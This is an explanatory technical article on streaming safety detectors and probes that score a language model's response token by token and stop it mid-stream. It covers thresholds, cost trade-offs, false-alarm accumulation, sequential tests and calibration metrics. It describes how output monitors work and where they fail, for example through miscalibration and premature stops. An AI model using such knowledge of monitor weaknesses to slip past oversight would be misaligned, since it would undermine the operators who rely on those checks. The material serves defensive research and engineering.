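# Calibrated scores and onset labels for safety detectors that can stop a model mid-response

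## What a safety filter does while a model is writing

A safety filter is software that checks the text entering or leaving a language model against a written policy and blocks text that breaks it. Chatbot operators commonly put one filter on the user's request and another on the model's response, since a request that looks innocent can still lead to a harmful answer. The response is harder to filter because the model writes it a little at a time, whereas the request arrives complete. Most chat products display the response as it is written, so a filter that waits for the end may finish checking only after the user has read everything. Some filters therefore check the response while the model is still writing and can stop it partway.

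### From token to decision

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words (75 English words are roughly 100 tokens). The prefix is the part of the response written so far. A detector is a model that reads a prompt, a response or a prefix and scores how unsafe it is. A streaming detector outputs a new score as each token, sentence or chunk arrives. A gate is the rule that turns scores into an action.

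*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how Qwen3Guard-Stream, an openly released streaming detector, works. The application sends the user's prompt to the language model and the detector at the same time, and may end the exchange there if the prompt scores badly. Otherwise the model begins to write, and each token goes to the detector as soon as it is generated. The detector scores the token together with the prompt and everything written before it. It includes the prompt because whether a reply is harmful can depend on what the user asked. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that opens by agreeing to hand over a recipe, which is safe or unsafe depending entirely on the request.

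Many detectors end their calculation with a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the logit z to a number between 0 and 1, so a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. The result looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

The gate compares the score with a threshold and acts if the score is at or above it. Otherwise, the text goes on to the user. Lenin and colleagues use two thresholds. Their gate fires when a single token scores at least 0.975, or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. A gate with one moderate threshold would react to isolated spikes, while a gate that waited for a long run of high scores would miss harmful replies of two or three tokens. Once the gate has fired, nothing the model writes next can reverse the decision. The application then cuts the stream, substitutes a safe ending, or lets the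 response finish and sends it for review. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a wrong stop is compared with letting a harmful response through.

### Waiting time against unsafe text on the screen

Suppose a user asks about a farm pesticide and the model answers in five sentences of 20 tokens each, writing one sentence per second. The first sentence explains what farmers use the product for, and the second describes how the law controls its sale. The third begins practical instructions for harming a person with it, and the fourth and fifth continue them. The onset is the first point at which the prefix, read in context, contains unsafe content. Here it falls in the third sentence, and for simplicity we assume it is that sentence's first token, token 41.

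Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that an operator who checks only the finished response has two bad choices. The application can hold the text back until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or display it immediately and withdraw it afterwards, when the harmful part has already leaked. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the interval between display and verdict an exposure window. Checking prefixes shortens the wait or the exposure, depending on whether the application holds text while the check runs. The wait and exposure for the pesticide response are as follows, given a detector that recognises the harmful content eight tokens after it begins.

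| Way of checking | Wait before the first words | Unsafe tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response, check once | 5 seconds plus one check | 0 |
| Show text at once, check at the end | none | 60 |
| Hold each sentence until its check is done | 1 second plus one check | 0 |
| Show text at once, score every token | none | 8 |

Holding each sentence until it has been checked seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, and *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this approach. A hidden buffer collects tokens until a sentence is complete. The detector then checks the text up to that point while the model writes the next sentence into the buffer, and the application displays only sentences that have passed. The user stays one sentence behind the model, but there is no further delay after the first sentence as long as each check takes less time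 than writing a sentence. The zero in the table still depends on the detector being right. If it wrongly passes sentence three, the user sees all 20 tokens of it.

Commercial tools offer several of these arrangements. OpenAI's Guardrails library checks the full response before displaying it by default, and its documentation page *Streaming vs Blocking* describes streaming as faster but less safe. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails also validates the entire response by default, but has a streaming mode that validates chunks of a size the operator sets. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, buffers one or more chunks by default and checks them before release, which adds some delay; it also offers an asynchronous mode, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The chunk size is adjustable here too. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters between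 checks, and a larger interval means fewer checks.

Checking less often also saves computation. The pesticide response needs one check if the detector waits for the end, five if it works by sentence, and 100 if it works by token. The computation each check takes depends on how the detector is built. When the Qwen Team simulated streaming with a detector made for complete texts, they resubmitted the whole accumulated response after every 32 tokens. A 320-token response then requires processing 1,760 tokens of response text, because the first 32 are processed ten times, the next 32 nine times, and so on. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the response. Lenin and colleagues report that their streaming detector takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 graphics processor handles 64 responses at a time. At that speed,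 the delay from computation is small compared with the time the model takes to write.

### Separate detectors and probes

Qwen3Guard-Stream, HaloGuard and SentGuard are separate models that read text, so an operator can attach them to any language model, including one that another company runs and makes available only through an interface. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads the internal activations of the model writing the response. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model already computes for every token, so a probe doesn't require running a second model over the text.

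The saving is large. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) attached a probe to three layers of Ling-3.0-flash and found that it increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45% at loads of 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Kavumba and colleagues note a drawback, which is that a probe needs access to the model's activations and is specific to one architecture and one version of the model. The Sing Team, for example, adapted its probe to each of the 29 openly available models its release covers.

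A probe also inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the model it reads. The Sing Team let two models of the same family write freely and compared the probe's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other detectors. Agreement was much higher on Ling-3.0-flash than on the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, with an average F1 (explained below) of 0.65 against 0.47. Because the reference labels came from other detectors, these figures measure agreement more than accuracy, but the gap is wide.

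### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 responses, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, the gate stops 90 of the unsafe ones and 45 of the safe ones.

- The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the gate stops: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe responses that it stops: 90 of 100, or 0.90.
- Precision is the share of its stops that are correct: 90 of 135, or 0.67.
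- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 / (0.67 + 0.90), or 0.77.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, needs no fixed threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.95 means that the unsafe response wins in 95 of 100 such pairs.

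Raising precision usually lowers recall. Li and colleagues built a gate that stops a response once the detector has marked k of its tokens as harmful. As they raised k towards 10, precision on harmful responses rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

When a detector checks a response as it is being written, a safe response has to pass every check, so Yu and colleagues count a false positive if any prefix triggers the detector. The false positive rate depends heavily on the test material. In their test on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 15.34% of safe responses. The Sing Team ran the same detector on responses to ordinary questions, including school mathematics and simple programming, and it flagged at most 0.06%. Sensitive subjects probably explain much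 of the difference, and wrong labels in the dataset may explain some of it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *FreoStream* that a detector may block a text on preventing overdoses at the word "overdose" because it has not seen the rest of the sentence.

A detector can be excellent at identifying unsafe responses but noticeably worse at locating the unsafe part within them. The Sing Team measured AUC at the response level, using the highest score in each response, and at the token level, using labels that mark where the unsafe part begins. Among the probes they trained on the same data, one that followed a method called Kelp had the best response-level AUC, 0.991, but a token-level AUC of only 0.919. Their own probe scored 0.989 at the response level and 0.948 at the token level.

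### Unsafe already, or unsafe by the end

Two sentences into the pesticide response, the model has written nothing harmful. The correct detector score at that point depends on which event the score is supposed to predict.

A present-risk score estimates the probability that the prefix is already unsafe, while a forecast score uses the prefix to estimate the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues use this distinction to separate detectors such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, which try to detect the first unsafe prefix, from their own StreamGuard. They train StreamGuard on sampled continuations of each prefix to predict how harmful the likely endings are.

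The two scores are related. Later text cannot remove unsafe content that the model has already written, so a response with an unsafe prefix is an unsafe response. Write P for the present risk, and q for the probability that unsafe content will appear later if there is none yet. The forecast F is then

F = P + (1 − P) × q.

After sentence two, P should be near 0, say 0.02. If the prompt was suspicious and the writing model tends to comply with such prompts, q might be 0.6, which makes F about 0.61. After sentence three, P jumps towards 1 and F rises with it. At the last token, nothing is left to write, so q is 0 and P and F are equal.

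With a threshold of 0.5, a gate that uses the forecast stops the response after sentence two, before any harm. A gate that uses present risk lets sentence two through and has to catch sentence three. But the forecast gate also makes false stops, which means it stops responses that would have stayed safe to the end. If the forecast of 0.61 is right, 39 of every 100 responses that begin this way would end harmlessly, perhaps with a warning about safe storage.

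A single score can reflect both present and future risk. The Sing Team describe their probe's output as a present-risk score, the safety risk of the prefix up to the current token. They took 500 prefixes labeled safe, recorded the probe's score at the last token of each, and had the model write eight continuations of each prefix, which a separate detector judged. About 2% of continuations were unsafe among the lowest-scoring prefixes, compared with about 43% among the highest-scoring. The score therefore helped predict future risk even though the text so far was harmless. But most continuations in the highest-scoring group were still safe, so a gate that stopped all of those prefixes would have been wrong more often than right.

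An operator can only make that calculation if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often cases are unsafe. For example, about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 should be unsafe. Neither F1 at one threshold nor AUC shows that scores are calibrated. Dividing every score by ten would lower a prefix's score from 0.61 to 0.061, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the responses would not change.

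It also needs labels that mark the token, sentence or longer span where the unsafe content starts. Li and colleagues report that their detector identifies harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average. In the 100-token pesticide response, that would be token 18, in the middle of the sentence about farming. Stopping there would be a premature stop, one that comes before the onset of unsafe content in a response that later becomes unsafe. Stopping at token 49 would mean a detection delay of eight tokens, and never stopping would be a miss. With a single unsafe label for the whole response, the stops at tokens 18 and 49 both count as correct, and the earlier one looks better.

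## How a score becomes a decision to stop

After each check, the gate either stops the response or lets it continue, and either choice can be a mistake. If the score is an accurate probability, the relative harm of the two mistakes determines the threshold. The decision is harder for a streaming gate because it may be repeated hundreds of times during a single response, and one wrong stop ruins a safe answer.

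### Weighing a false stop against a miss

Let p be the probability that a response is unsafe, C_false the cost of a false stop and C_miss the cost of a miss. Stopping costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, because it is a mistake only if the response is safe. Continuing costs p × C_miss. Stopping is at least as cheap as continuing when

(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

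If a miss is nine times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The gate then stops some responses that are 90% likely to be harmless. Similarly, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so an operator doesn't have to put a number on either.

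Elkan's general formula also covers correct decisions that carry a loss. Suppose a person reviews every stop, which adds a loss of 1. A false stop now has a total loss of 2. A correct stop has a loss of 1, so a miss is only 8 worse than a correct stop. The threshold therefore rises to 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.2.

The formula leads to wrong decisions if the detector is overconfident, meaning that its scores are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the true logit is half the reported one. A reported score of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, so the true odds are 1 to 3 and the true probability is 0.25. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 therefore lets through responses with a real risk of up to 25%. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false stop, the expected loss at a real risk of 20% is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for continuing and 0.8 for stopping. When false stops are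 the worse mistake, overconfidence makes the gate stop too often. With a threshold of 0.9, it stops responses with a real risk of only 75%.

Even with accurate scores, the formula is incomplete because it compares only stopping now with never stopping. A streaming gate can also wait for more text before deciding. For a response with p = 0.15, the expected loss is 0.85 from stopping and 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 from never stopping, so stopping is better under the formula. But if the next sentence will make clear whether the response is unsafe, and displaying that sentence causes a loss of 2 if it is harmful, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. Waiting is especially attractive when p is a forecast and the model has not yet written anything harmful, as after the second sentence of the pesticide response.

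### When uncalibrated scores are good enough

The operator can fully compensate for the detector's overconfidence by adjusting the threshold. When the real risk is 0.1, the detector gives a score of about 0.012, so a gate that stops at 0.012 makes the same decisions as a gate with accurate scores and a threshold of 0.1. This works for any distortion that keeps the scores in the same order.

An operator with one detector, one cost ratio and a representative set of labeled responses can therefore find the threshold by trial. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes adding up the costs on validation data at each candidate threshold and keeping the one with the lowest total. Elkan recommends a similar approach for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but give them probabilities that are too extreme.

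Lenin and colleagues chose their thresholds of 0.975 and 0.70 in much this way, searching a grid in steps of 0.025, but they looked for a high F1 rather than a low penalty for errors. They searched on the same six benchmarks they reported results on. To check how much this inflated the scores, they also chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, and the average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. Separate thresholds for each benchmark would have added about three points, but in deployment there is no way to know which benchmark the next response will resemble.

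Thresholds found by this kind of search don't reflect how bad the operator considers a false stop compared with a miss. If 0.975 came from the cost formula, a false stop would have to be 39 times as bad as a miss, which hardly anyone running a safety filter would accept.

Accurate probabilities become important when some misses are much worse than others, as a miss on instructions for a weapon is far worse than one on a crude insult. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, describes a probe that covers 29 fine-grained risk categories. Each category has its own threshold, and the probe flags a token if any category reaches its threshold. The thresholds also differ between prompts and responses, and between text and images, so there could be more than a hundred. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can calculate each threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a false stop. The threshold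 is 0.01 where a miss is 99 times as bad, and 0.2 where it is four times as bad. If the scores aren't calibrated, the operator needs enough labeled examples to tune every threshold separately, and there may be very few for the rarest and most dangerous categories.

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) argues in general terms that calibrated predictions let people decide after training how heavily to weigh each kind of error. The alternative is to build that weighting into training. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that one such method, MetaCost, requires retraining whenever the weighting changes, while a single model with adjustable thresholds can serve operators with very different priorities.

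Calibration also matters when an operator combines detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes taking a weighted average of the logits from a probe and a separate detector, and finds that equal weights are close to the best choice. Suppose the probe outputs a logit of 4 and the other detector outputs −2. With equal weights, the average is 1, which gives a score of 0.73. If the probe is overconfident and its logit should have been 2, the average should have been 0 and the score 0.5. The overconfidence has the same effect as doubling the probe's weight.

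### Correcting for how common unsafe responses are

Developers usually train detectors on data with a large share of unsafe responses, because a detector learns little from a class with few examples. Its scores then reflect that share. Suppose half of the training responses were unsafe and the scores are accurate for that mixture, but only 1% of the responses in live traffic are unsafe. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds that a response is unsafe are 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 99 in traffic, so the correct odds for that score are 99 times lower, which is 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The corrected probability is 1/12, about 0.08.

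In general, if b is the unsafe share in training and b′ the unsafe share in use,

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Elkan proves an equivalent formula. An operator can either apply it to the scores or leave them unchanged and move the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false stop, the gate should act once the real probability reaches 0.1, which in this example is a reported score of 0.917. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a rule in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a reported-score threshold of 0.99.

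The formula needs a value for b, which isn't always available. For example, Lenin and colleagues trained one model on data that was 30.2% unsafe and fine-tuned a copy on data that was 50.2% unsafe. They released the average of the two sets of weights, so no single unsafe share describes the detector's training data.

Elkan's proof also assumes that only the base rate differs between the training data and traffic, so safe responses look the same in both, and so do unsafe ones. This assumption is often badly wrong for safety filters. For example, Qwen3Guard-Stream's false positive rate was 15.34% in Yu and colleagues' test on a sensitive dataset but at most 0.06% on ordinary questions. Suppose the detector catches 90% of unsafe responses and 1% of traffic is unsafe. If the safe traffic resembles the sensitive dataset, about 6% of flagged responses are unsafe. If it resembles the ordinary questions,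 about 94% are. Correcting for the base rate can't account for this difference, because the base rate is 1% in both cases.

### How false alarms accumulate

The cost formula treats a response as one decision, but a streaming gate may check it at every token. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a safe prefix 0.1% of the time and the gate stops at the first flag. If the checks were independent, a safe 500-token response would pass all of them with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61, so the gate would stop 39% of such responses. It would stop about 10% of safe responses that are 100 tokens long and 86% of those that are 2,000 tokens long.

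Scores within one response are strongly correlated. The 200th and 201st prefixes differ by a single token, so a detector that classifies one correctly will usually classify the other correctly too, and its mistakes cluster in a minority of responses. If all 500 checks always gave the same result, the gate would stop 0.1% of safe responses. If they behaved like 20 independent checks, it would stop 2%. The worst case is 50%, which happens if no safe response gets more than one false flag. The same per-token error rate can produce any result in this range, so the operator has to run the gate over complete safe responses and count how many it stops.

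Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign responses when it read each one once, at the end, and 36.8% when it scored every prefix. Repeated checking can't explain the whole increase, because the detector had no training on unfinished text, but users would lose the wrongly flagged answers whatever the cause.

Checking less often reduces false alarms. *PGuard* can output a score only once every few tokens while still updating its internal memory with every token. If checks were independent, going from 500 to 20 would cut the chance of at least one false alarm from 39% to 2%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because most of the skipped checks would have nearly duplicated the remaining ones.

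### How many of the stopped responses are unsafe

An accurate score does give a guarantee that holds for any number of checks. It concerns precision and not the false positive rate.

Let S_t be the true probability that the response is unsafe, given the prompt and the whole prefix at check t. The gate stops at the first check where S_t is at least c. Now consider all the responses that it stops at, say, the seventh check. The gate selected them using only text that it had seen by then, and S_7 already takes all of that text into account. The share of these responses that are unsafe must therefore equal the average of their S_7 values, each of which is at least c. The same reasoning applies to every other check, so at least a fraction c of all stopped responses are unsafe. If T is the check at which the gate stops,

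P(unsafe | stopped) = E[S_T | stopped] ≥ c.

The argument works for both present-risk and forecast scores, as long as "unsafe" refers to the event the score predicts. With a threshold of 0.1, the guarantee allows up to nine wrong stops for each correct one, which an operator accepts by treating a miss as nine times worse than a wrong stop.

The argument holds only if the score makes full use of the prefix. Developers usually test only whether scores match observed frequencies on average, perhaps separately at each position. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses end unsafe. At the first check, a forecast detector gives a score of 0.5 to the 100 unsafe responses and to 100 safe ones, and 0 to the rest. At the second check, it does the same but with a different 100 safe responses. The scores at each check are perfectly calibrated when considered separately, since half of the responses scored 0.5 are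 unsafe and none of those scored 0 are.

A gate with a threshold of 0.5 stops 200 responses at the first check and another 100 at the second. All of the second group are safe, so only a third of the stopped responses are unsafe, rather than the half that a score of 0.5 implies. If each later check stops another 100 safe responses, the gate has stopped all 1,000 by the ninth check and its precision is 10%, no better than stopping responses at random. This happens because each later score is calculated without using the earlier ones. In this example, a response that scored 0 and then 0.5 is certainly safe. To check a real detector for this problem, a developer can collect the responses at the moment their scores first cross the threshold and count how many are unsafe.

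For a forecast, the same reasoning limits how often the gate stops anything at all. Let p0 be the forecast before the first token, and consider responses that share this starting value. A fraction p0 of them would end unsafe. At least a fraction c of the stopped ones are unsafe, and the unsafe responses that the gate stops can't outnumber all the unsafe responses. Therefore

P(maximum score ≥ c) ≤ p0 / c.

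If p0 is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, the gate stops at most 2% of responses, however many checks it makes. At most half of those stops are false. For a suspicious prompt with p0 = 0.6, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative, but the gate would stop the response before its first word anyway.

The bound is a case of Ville's inequality, a 1939 result about non-negative quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) states it in terms of the starting value, which here is p0. An accurate forecast meets the condition, because if people could expect it to rise, it would already be too low. A present-risk score does not meet it, because the score starts near 0 before the model writes anything and can only be expected to rise as more text arrives.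 For that score, the bound uses the overall share of responses that end unsafe in place of p0.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Few operators can rely on a detector's scores being true probabilities, but a sequential test offers another way to control false alarms. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst decides in advance when to look at the data. A gate that applies such a test to every prefix, stopping when the result crosses the threshold, produces too many false alarms. Farzaneh and Simeone identify this kind of repeated testing as p-hacking.

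*E-valuator* (2025) develops a sequential test for AI agents, which work through a task in steps while a second model scores their progress. The test raises an alarm when the scores suggest that the agent will fail. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets out the statistic behind it, which for a safety filter would be

M_t = probability of the scores so far if the response is unsafe / probability of the same scores if it is safe.

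M is the probability of the scores so far in an unsafe response divided by their probability in a safe one. It starts at 1. If each new score is twice as likely in an unsafe response as in a safe one, given the scores before it, M doubles with every sentence and reaches 128 after seven. Among safe responses, M stays at 1 on average, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of them. A gate that stops a response when M reaches 100 therefore stops at most 1% of safe responses, however long they are. This limit holds even when the scores are correlated, because M uses the probability of the whole sequence.

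Multiplying the original odds by M gives the current odds that the response is unsafe. At a base rate of 1%, M = 100 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 100 to 99, which is a probability of about one half. So a gate that stops only 1% of safe responses may still be wrong in nearly half of its stops.

The guarantee is exact only if the two probabilities are right, and a developer must estimate them from labeled score sequences, which is manageable for a few sentences but much harder for 500 tokens. The threshold 1/α can also be very conservative. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a lower threshold, set on calibration data, that detects more. Its guarantee is weaker because an unlucky calibration sample can push the false alarm rate above the target.

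*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) avoids the estimation. Its method decides when a model solving a mathematics problem can stop reasoning, and it works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each chunk of text, bets up to half of it on a signal being above its recent trend. If the signal has no tendency to rise, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

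Applying that guarantee to safety would require further evidence. It holds only for signals that don't tend to rise, and a harmless answer that moves from farming into toxicology could produce the steady rise that triggers the test. The method is also slow. Wealth can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per chunk, so it needs at least 12 chunks to reach 100. With one chunk per sentence, the pesticide response would end before the gate could act.

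### Smoothing scores and counting flags

Developers use simpler rules in practice. The simplest is to stop at the first token that the detector judges unsafe, which Wang and colleagues treat as the standard arrangement. This is the same as comparing the highest score so far with the threshold. It is the fastest rule, but the risk of a false alarm accumulates over every token.

Other rules require more than one token of evidence. In the following example, the detector gives benign tokens a logit of −3 (a score of 0.05) and harmful tokens a logit of 3 (a score of 0.95). The model writes 200 benign tokens and then a harmful passage. The threshold is 0.5 except in the second row.

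| Rule | Harmful tokens before the stop | Effect of one stray benign token scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score so far | 1 | false stop |
| One score of 0.975, or two in a row of 0.70 | 2 | none |
| Average of the last 16 logits | 8 | none |
| Ten flagged tokens in total | 10 | counts as one of the ten |
| Average of all logits so far | 200 | none |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes the average score over all tokens among its baseline methods. This average is reasonable for judging a finished text, but in a stream, a long harmless opening can keep it low until the harmful passage is about as long as the opening. A moving average avoids this because it covers only the most recent tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that smoothing a probe's logits works best with a window of about 16 tokens, and that performance falls with much longer windows.

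If a token's score were the true probability given the whole prefix, smoothing could only make the score worse, because it would already reflect everything the earlier text revealed. Smoothing over a 16-token window helps, so the probe's scores are not those true probabilities. An average of calibrated scores is generally not calibrated, so an operator who wants to use the cost formula has to calibrate the smoothed score itself.

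Requiring several flags before stopping a response quickly reduces false stops if the detector's errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token and responses of 500 tokens, the gate stops 39% of safe responses when it requires one flag, 9% when it requires two and 1.4% when it requires three. Real flags tend to cluster because one ambiguous phrase can produce several, which makes the improvement smaller.

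Li and colleagues' gate counts flags over the whole response, whether or not they are consecutive, so scattered false flags can add up and stop a long safe response. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row, and Lenin and colleagues adopted this rule for the lower of their two thresholds. Their multilingual detector needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can never stop a harmful reply of one or two tokens. For the English detector, they ruled out any gate with this limitation. They note that rules requiring long runs do well on benchmarks, where very short harmful replies are too rare to affect the average.

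Li and colleagues found that a larger k raised precision but lowered recall. They suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service. About 44% of the responses in their dataset are harmful. At the precision and recall they measured, 1,000 responses from this dataset would give about 83 false stops and 4 misses with k = 1, and about 8 false stops and 40 misses with k = 10. The larger k avoids about 75 false stops but adds about 35 misses, so under the cost rule k = 1 is better if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false stop.

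The answer is very different if only 1% of responses are unsafe. If the detector's error rates stay the same, raising k from 1 to 10 would reduce false stops from about 147 to about 15 per 1,000 responses, while misses would rise only from 0.1 to 0.9. Choosing k = 1 would then be worthwhile only if a miss were roughly 170 times as bad as a false stop. An operator who copied the best k from the benchmark could easily make the wrong choice.

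### Releasing only checked sentences

All of these rules trade false stops against harmful text on the user's screen, because collecting more evidence means displaying more tokens. A buffer weakens this tradeoff by letting the detector read text before the user sees it. Yu and colleagues' SentGuard displays only checked sentences, so waiting for more evidence delays the response without showing the user more harmful text.

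This adds a third choice to the calculation. Suppose that briefly holding the text does 0.09 times as much harm as one false stop, and that the delay is long enough to settle whether the response is unsafe. Holding then does less expected harm than continuing if p is above 0.01, and less than stopping if p is below 0.91. Only very confident scores would justify continuing or stopping at once. One more sentence rarely settles the question completely, so the real range for holding is narrower. Yu and colleagues allow for such cases with a third label, "uncertain", and operators can respond to it by intervening or continuing to monitor.

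SentGuard's delay was estimated in a simulation that replayed responses at different writing speeds with a fixed checking time. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused during every check, the total delay would be 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. SentGuard instead runs its checks while the model writes. At speeds up to 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, so only the final check adds delay, for a total of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, slightly faster than the detector can check it, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. Delays could be longer on a busy server, where checks have to queue.

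Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, and it wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On Safe-RLHF, it caught 98.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences but flagged 15.2% of safe ones. On WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, it caught 88.7% and wrongly flagged 4.5%. Yu and colleagues counted sentences from the start of the response rather than from the onset, so some of the early detections may be premature stops.

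The buffer does not reduce false stops. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a false positive rate of 7.41% means about 73 false stops per 1,000 responses, against at most 10 correct ones. Even if SentGuard caught every unsafe response, the gate would be worth running only if a miss did more than about seven times as much harm as a false stop. The false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since the safe responses in these benchmarks are disproportionately about sensitive subjects.

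## Measuring and repairing the calibration of safety detectors

The cost formula gives a sensible threshold only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, so an operator has to check whether they are. Many detectors are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" instead of giving a score, and a developer has to turn that answer into a probability before measuring calibration.

### Turning an answer into a probability

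Before a language model writes a token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Developers take the logits of the two label words, ignore all the others, and calculate

p(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe).

The score is the sigmoid of the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, so logits of 5 and 3 give a score of 0.88. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) obtained scores from nine detectors this way in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Some of the nine use other label words, such as "yes" and "no".

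The method needs the logits, which some companies don't reveal. The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models classify about 1,400 texts and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Every model's ratings were better calibrated than its token probabilities, but the token probabilities better separated correct answers from mistakes.

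Detectors that write out their reasoning before the label can produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one such detector's scores were at 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning had already determined the label. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, the detector kept only about a tenth of its recall.

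### Comparing scores with outcomes

To measure calibration, a developer sorts labeled responses into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of its responses that are unsafe. The following table shows this comparison for 1,000 hypothetical responses.

| Score band | Responses | Average score | Share unsafe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
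| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram groups examples by score and plots the share of each group that is unsafe against the group's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. This detector is overconfident, so its points lie above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high ones.

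The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each band:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8%.

Small samples inflate ECE. If a band holds 20 responses with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5, the observed unsafe share will still differ by chance from 0.5, by about 0.09 on average. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these differences don't cancel out across bands. Hu pooled the datasets for the main ECE figures to reduce this effect.

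The Brier score and log loss need no bands. Let p be the unsafe probability the detector gives a response, and let y be 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all responses. Log loss is the average over all responses of −ln p when the response is unsafe and −ln(1 − p) when it is safe. Lower values are better for both.

Both measures also depend on how well the detector separates safe from unsafe responses. Suppose a group of responses all have score s, and a share r of them are unsafe. Their Brier score is

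(s − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses in the group, and the detector can reduce it only by giving the two kinds different scores. A calibrated detector therefore usually has a Brier score above zero, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. An unsafe response with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.0001 adds 9.2, while a squared error cannot exceed 1. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.127 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 0.119 for Google's ShieldGemma 9B, but log losses of 1.69 and 0.40. Giving every text a score of 0.5 would produce a log loss of 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's most confident mistakes made its probabilities worse than a constant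 0.5, even though it classifies most texts correctly.

### What a low ECE can hide

Most studies of detectors calculate ECE from confidence, the probability of whichever label the detector chose. An unsafe score of 0.05 becomes a "safe" label with confidence 0.95, and the study checks how often labels with that confidence are correct. A gate needs the unsafe probability itself, and calculating ECE from confidence can let errors in that probability cancel out.

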